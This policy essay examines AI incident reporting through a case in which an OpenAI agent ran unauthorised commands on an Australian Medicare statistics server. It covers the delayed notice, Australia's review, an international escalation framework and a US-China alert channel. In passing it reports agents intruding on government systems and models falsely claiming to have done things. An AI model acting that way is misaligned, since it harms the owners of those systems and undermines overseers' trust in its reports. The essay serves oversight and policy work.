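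Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents. Kwon said the company had found no further cybersecurity incidents on Australian sites and would adjust its approach if it found more. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

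Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites against AI agents, including those that criminals operate. The advice is harder to accept because Kwon's company did not report the hole in August, but it is sensible. The portal was an old system, and Gallagher has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform.

### Could OpenAI have written in August?

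OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. There is something to this defence. An agent's own record can be wrong, because models sometimes claim to have done things they have not done. A company that searches billions of runs will also get many false matches. If an automated search wrongly flagged only one run in ten million, a billion runs would still produce 100 false alarms:

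1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 false alarms

Sending all 100 to their supposed victims would waste a lot of other people's time. An early mistake could also frighten the public. Medicare covers the whole country, and many people would think a "Medicare hack" meant that someone had read their medical records, even though the portal held only statistics.

But OpenAI's security team had gone beyond an automated match by 12 August, because it had documented this particular incident. How much the team had established by then is not public. If its record identified the server and showed commands running on it, OpenAI had enough for a private provisional notice, such as this invented one:

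> One of our AI agents appears to have run commands on your Medicare statistics server early on 19 June, without permission. It may have read non-public files, but we have not yet checked which. Please keep your server logs and consider taking the portal offline. We will phone you within 24 hours with the commands the agent used.

Such a notice is most likely to be wrong about what the agent read and whether its commands worked. Services Australia could check both against its own server more directly than OpenAI could. A false warning would have taken up a few days of a security team's time, since the agency needed only from Friday to Tuesday to confirm the real flaw.

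OpenAI's delay left a working way into a government server open for another 29 days. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI waited almost 70 times longer than those ten hours. Burke's figure may not fit this flaw well, because OpenAI had told nobody about it and no evidence has emerged that anyone else used it. But another agent, or an attacker with one, could have found the same flaw independently.

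The extra weeks allowed OpenAI to tell recipients in September that it had found no evidence of access to personal information. But it could have warned them earlier and sent that finding as an update, much as manufacturers follow an early warning with an assessment under Europe's Cyber Resilience Act.

The case for delaying publication is stronger. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A provisional notice could propose a date for any public statement, so that the recipient has time to make repairs and neither side surprises the other.

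### How the notice moved through the government

OpenAI's email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, but the security team didn't find it until Friday afternoon, during a "daily sweep" of the mailbox. Staff checking every 24 hours should have seen it by early Friday, so they either skipped Thursday's check or overlooked the email. Information Age does not report which. Unlike the Optus emails, this one had gone to a mailbox that staff were supposed to read every day.

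Staff began triaging the notice on Friday but did not start the initial validation until Monday. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, then warned other technology executives of a potential vulnerability. Analysts at the 24-hour operations centre worked on it that night. The agency confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with help from its penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. Repairs had started by then.

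Services Australia confirmed the flaw four days after opening the email. That delay was not disastrous for its own system, but it mattered more for everyone else. HeadTopics reports that the agency took four days to investigate the hack and report it to the ASD. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, which has the most relevant expertise, learned of it about four days after the agency confirmed the flaw. None of them could warn other agencies before then.

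Such warnings can be valuable because agencies often share software. In October the government took down and urgently patched several websites after researchers found vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

A two-step rule would be better than sending every public tip straight to the Prime Minister's office, because many tips are wrong. If a credible sender reports that an agent has already run commands on a government server, the agency would call the ASD within 24 hours, before validating the report. Once someone confirms the report, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the relevant minister's office would hear the same day. Under this rule, the ASD would have known by Saturday 12 September and the minister's office by Tuesday 15 September.

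Earlier audits suggest the slow handling was not just bad luck. The Australian National Audit Office judged the design of Services Australia's incident procedures only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports on the office's later privacy audit, which found that the agency had processed only 27 per cent of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. The agency's privacy incidents had roughly tripled in four years, to 11,413 in 2024–25, although its performance improved in the following quarter. The second audit is weaker evidence about the portal because it concerned personal information, and the agent apparently saw none. Still, an agency with that many incidents may struggle to recognise an unusual one.

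### The rapid review

The government commissioned a "rapid review" of the breach in September. On 10 November it released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, so outsiders cannot read what the reviewers concluded about the missed intrusion, the unread email or the nine days.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several other bodies, including the ASD and Services Australia. The reviewers needed help from Services Australia's staff, who knew most about what had happened, but this meant the agency was helping to assess its own mistakes. That makes the decision to withhold the findings harder to defend. The public learned more about the government's delays from the documents Senator Payman requested.

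Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the recommendations most relevant to reporting. In the third, the reviewers advise the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among other things. In the fourth, they suggest exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Including near misses would let a developer report the agent's failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, an event that neither California's law nor the European Code clearly covers.

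The changes to agencies' procedures have had less attention. HeadTopics reports that the government will clarify when agencies must report and escalate vulnerabilities and cyber incidents, and will push them to improve their incident response and disconnect systems that do not need to be on the internet. These changes could shorten a delay like the seven and a half days after Services Australia found the email, but they could not have made OpenAI write sooner.

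Under the eighth recommendation, officials will consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. They will also consider an offence for cases where a model causes harm and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough.

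Nobody has tested whether the June break-in was a crime under existing law. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but ITPro notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions. Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. At least seven government bodies knew about the breach by then, but apparently none had filed a formal report.

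### Protection for companies that report promptly

The reviewers compared the protection they had in mind with Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the authorities may use information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Such rules let a company tell the authorities what went wrong with less fear that a regulator will use the notice against it.

Relief from penalties is a different and larger concession. HeadTopics reports that companies making timely reports are expected to receive some protection from penalties, but does not say how much. The law firm Piper Alderman's note *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the government's announcement did not address limited-use protection.

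The Medicare case gives the best argument for some legal protection for developers that report incidents. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only by searching its own records. If every discovery led to a large fine, a developer would have a reason to search less carefully. It would also worry about mistakes in an early notice and might delay it until its lawyers were satisfied.

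If a prompt email cancelled the penalty for a break-in, a developer could send emails instead of keeping its agents under control. Australia could avoid this by protecting the contents of a notice and any honest mistakes in it, while leaving the company liable for the break-in itself. A regulator could still investigate using server logs and other evidence. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach.

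The government also has to decide what happens when a company misses the deadline. If protection lasted for 72 hours after the first record of an incident, OpenAI would have lost it on 15 August and then had no more to gain from reporting on the fifth day than on the fiftieth. Protection that shrinks gradually, or a penalty that grows with each day of delay, would give a company that is already late a reason to report sooner.

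### The rules Australia has yet to write

In Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. It now plans to use them to impose six duties on frontier AI companies. The companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
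- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The first duty seems to cover internal models like the one that entered the portal. But when reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny.

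Piper Alderman notes that the announcement included no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which companies are covered. None of the six duties sets a deadline in hours, a severity tier or a contact point. The strength of the reporting duty is also unsettled. The reviewers asked the government to "consider" time-bound reporting, the government promised "rapid" notification, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report rogue models immediately. A developer could defend almost any delay of a few days as "rapid", though probably not a delay of 29 days.

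Albanese said the national standards were due by the end of 2026 and would require a proper way of notifying the government, according to HeadTopics. The protections will also need legislation. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, a German news agency report, reported that the bill was expected in early 2027. In late November, Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reported that the government still planned to legislate the protections in 2027.

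Until then, notifying the Australian government remains voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the October hearings that they decide whether to report, and welcomed a mandatory duty, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

A useful standard would start the deadline when a developer first records a credible sign of an intrusion, and would allow the developer to send an incomplete notice. It would name two recipients, the affected agency and a central duty desk, so that if one neglected its mailbox, the other would still receive the notice. The duty desk would need people who understand both AI agents and government networks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where such people appear in the government's plan.

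The government could do some of this without waiting for parliament. It could publish a staffed telephone number for AI developers now and ask OpenAI and Anthropic to test it at 2:42 a.m.

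## When other governments are told

OpenAI is an American company, but its agent broke into an Australian government website. None of the three American state laws lists a foreign government as a recipient of incident reports. An agent can enter systems in several countries within minutes, and a thief can run a stolen model anywhere. If a developer reports only to its own government, the officials who could protect the affected servers may not learn of the incident.

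Other governments could learn of an incident through two different duties. A developer's duty requires a company to report to its regulators, while a state's duty requires a government to warn other governments, usually under a treaty.

A government's duty to notify other governments depends on the developer's duty to notify it. Suppose an American developer's agent enters a Chinese ministry's server during a test and copies some files, but injures nobody. The developer would probably not have to report this under any of the three state laws, so the United States might have nothing to send China even if it had promised a prompt warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on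 a threshold for telling each other.

### Eight checks for an international response

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a forum post by Gomez and Machado, proposes eight checks for deciding which incidents need international action. It summarises a longer 2026 preprint by the same team. An assessor takes each incident through the checks and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means other countries or developers should receive a warning or provide help, and "discard" means the incident needs no international action.

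1. Cause: the assessor asks whether an AI system helped to cause the incident. Doubtful cases stay in the process while the assessor gathers evidence.
2. Scope: the assessor removes incidents in any excluded field, such as military use.
3. Immediate triggers: the assessor escalates at once if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down the system.
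4. Pattern: the assessor looks for earlier events with the same root cause and adds their harm together. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Harm: the assessor grades the harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic, and escalates at either of the top two levels.
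6. Spread: the assessor escalates if harm has occurred in at least two countries. If harm is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise sends an alert.
7. Irreversible harm: the assessor escalates if permanent damage in one country has consequences for others, even though the incident itself has stopped spreading.
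8. Near misses: the assessor sends an alert if the event could have caused severe harm and the same fault could affect other developers or countries.

The team's position on military incidents is inconsistent. The full version lists no excluded fields, but the team discarded a military targeting case because of a military exclusion when it tested the framework.

A hypothetical incident shows how the checks work. During a test, an American developer's agent breaks into a Portuguese company that makes booking software for clinics. The agent alters an update to the software, and two Portuguese clinics lose a day's appointments. The developer has stopped the agent, but clinics in Spain and Brazil are due to download the same update that night.

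The developer's logs establish the cause, and the software is civilian. No immediate trigger applies, because the developer has confirmed that the agent is no longer running. Nineteen days earlier, another agent on the same test network reached an outside server but did no damage. The two events share a technical cause, so the assessor considers them together, but the combined harm is still only minor or substantial. At the sixth check, the assessor finds that harm is about to cross two borders and that people in both Spain and Brazil have to block the update, so the result is "escalate".

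If the software company had withdrawn the update in time and the clinics had restored their bookings from a backup, the incident would have reached the eighth check. The assessor would then ask whether hundreds of clinics could have lost their schedules and whether other developers use the same faulty test network. If both answers were yes, an alert would follow.

Under the sixth check, even minor harm in more than one country could lead to escalation. Unwanted posts on one wiki in Germany and another in Japan could be enough. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about misaligned agents, so governments could receive dozens of trivial cases if the check were applied literally. Setting a minimum level of harm for this check would prevent that.

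The Medicare breach shows the opposite problem. The known harm was slight, affected one country and was not spreading. Assessed on its own, the breach could reach the last check without triggering an alert, and the assessor might then discard it unless it could have become severe. The team does list missing information as a reason for an alert, which would fit Australia's situation, but no check directly covers whether the victim and the developer are in different countries. Adding one would catch such cases early.

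### Missing definitions and data

The team tried the checks on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The escalated cases included a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-backed attackers used Anthropic's Claude against targets in several countries. The checks worked best for distinct events like this one, where investigators could trace the model's role.

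The tests worked less well for psychological harm and large-scale manipulation. The upper levels of the harm scale describe tangible results, and assessors have no agreed way to compare emotional dependence on a chatbot with a financial loss. Psychological harm and manipulation can also continue for years. A chatbot used worldwide that harms a small share of its users every week would always pass the test for cross-border spread. The team would therefore set a baseline and escalate only an abnormal increase, but developers have not agreed on what to count or what level is normal.

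Gomez and Machado also warn that legal definitions can be too slow to apply in an emergency. An engineer can check whether weights have left a server, but may need a lawyer to decide whether an event infringes fundamental rights under European law. They suggest agreeing in advance on measurable signs to use in place of the legal test.

The data problem is harder to solve from inside one company. A developer can check whether two of its incidents involved the same model or network, but it cannot see that three competitors' models have started behaving the same way. Somebody would have to collect reports from all of them. Even that might not be enough, because intelligence agencies and journalists, not AI developers, discovered some of the state-run influence campaigns in the tests. Investigators linked some of those events months or years later, long after the 90-day limit for finding a pattern.

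The framework helps officials decide when to involve other governments, but it does not include a contact number or a deadline for notifying them. Two older treaties offer models for both.

### Contacts for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. An American plant must call its county and the NRC, but under the convention the government is responsible for warning other countries.

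The International Health Regulations of 2005 create a similar duty for disease outbreaks. Each country designates a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times and that sends notices to the World Health Organization.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety in another country | Any case of four listed diseases, or an event that meets at least two of four criteria |
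| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event |
| Recipient | Countries that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | WHO, which can inform other countries |
| Contacts | A national contact point available continuously | A national focal point accessible at all times |
| Keeping the list current | Countries must promptly report changes, and the IAEA maintains the list | Countries must update their details continuously and confirm them every year |

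The health regulations set four criteria for an event: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel and trade. Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype are always reportable. Officials do not have to establish the cause of an outbreak before they report it. The immediate triggers in the AI framework are similar to the list of diseases, because a stolen frontier model is serious enough to report before anyone has measured the harm.

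The nuclear convention serves recipients better because a country can warn an affected neighbour directly, without going through an international office. The health regulations set a clearer deadline of 24 hours, but it starts only after the country has made its own assessment. The regulations expect national officials to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a government that delays its assessment can also delay the start of the 24 hours.

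WHO's published timeline of the Covid-19 pandemic records an early delay in getting information from China. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of the Wuhan health authority. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and again the next day. Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January. The International Health Regulations require a country to reply to such a request, or at least acknowledge it, within 24 hours, and then to send the information it has. WHO already knew which focal point to ask, so a better contact list would not have prevented the two-day delay.

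The regulations allow WHO to use information from other sources and to ask a country to verify it, so WHO did not have to wait for China to decide that the outbreak was reportable. No international body has this power over AI incidents. A government that suspected a foreign AI agent of breaking into its servers would have to ask the developer or the other government, and no treaty would require either to answer by a deadline.

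Copying the health deadlines could still leave the victim waiting days for a warning. Suppose the payroll company is abroad and the developer has to report the break-in to its own government within 72 hours. That government takes 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to notify the foreign government, which then takes 48 hours to trace the company.

72 + 48 + 24 + 48 = 192 hours, or 8 days

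All these officials could meet their deadlines while the passwords still worked. As with a victim at home, the developer should call the company directly, along with the foreign country's computer emergency team. Notice between governments is more useful for tasks a company cannot do, such as identifying every affected agency or telling military commanders that an intrusion was an accident.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

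The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's 25 September announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's term for AI. It also quotes China's State Council, which announced a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due no later than November.

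Neither announcement defined an incident, and the difference in vocabulary may also matter. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI ("super intelligence"), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. If American officials came to use "super intelligence" only for the most capable models, they might not report an incident involving an older model, even if China expected to be told.

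On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That works for an agent under its developer's control but less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer's government may know nothing about what a user in a third country does with it.

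As of 17 November, the American and Chinese governments had not said who would staff the alert channel, what would count as reportable or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China and had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade teams had also discussed AI before the September summit. These officials can negotiate an agreement, but they are unlikely to read server logs themselves. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff.

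It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. These accounts mention neither a separate session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel.

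The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange the governments had in mind. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that a first conversation about risks was the most realistic goal. A working channel requires more than a conversation. It needs two staffed desks with each other's current numbers, and a test call that someone answers.

### Secrecy, rivalry and false alarms

A notice can reveal secrets. If the United States told China that an agent had broken through a particular defence, Chinese officials would learn something about both the model and the defence. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. A useful first notice can stay within that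 limit by describing what the agent did and leaving out how the developer trained it, which the recipient doesn't need to know.

Military incidents are harder, because even a system's location may be secret. The nuclear convention handles a similar difficulty by requiring notice of accidents at reactors and other listed facilities, but making notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agreement could similarly begin with civilian developers. It would miss some of the most dangerous incidents but still cover break-ins like those at Hugging Face and Services Australia.

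Governments may also keep quiet to protect a strategic advantage. If a government warns a rival that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, the rival learns that a copy is available to buy or steal. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, said China remains close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence (VOA). A government could warn allies and likely targets of stolen weights first, and give a rival only the information it needs to protect itself. Keeping quiet about an intrusion into the rival's own systems gives little advantage, because the rival may find the agent in its logs anyway.

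False alarms could be more dangerous between rival states than between a company and its regulator. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack (EconoTimes). That is a good reason to agree on the wording and the response in advance, but a weaker one for staying silent. If China traced an intrusion to an American laboratory before American officials mentioned it, Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

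A government could also describe a real attack as an accident. The recipient should therefore check any notice against its own records, and should remain free to investigate or respond after accepting it. The sender can help by giving exact times and network addresses, and by correcting mistakes through the same channel.

The seniority of the officials contacted should depend on the danger. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. For a break-in at a public statistics website, one government's technical staff can notify their counterparts in the other. If presidents called each other about every stray AI agent, their staff would soon start screening the calls.

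The remaining question is who decides to send a notice. A developer understands its model best but has commercial reasons to call an incident minor. Its government has diplomatic and military reasons to do the same. A foreign victim has the strongest interest in disclosure but may not know that anything has happened. Governments could reduce this discretion with a short list of events that officials must always report, as the health regulations do for four diseases. The list could include stolen frontier weights, an agent that its developer cannot stop, and any confirmed intrusion into another government's systems. For other events, a country that suspects a foreign model was involved should be able to ask the developer's government and receive an initial answer within 24 hours.
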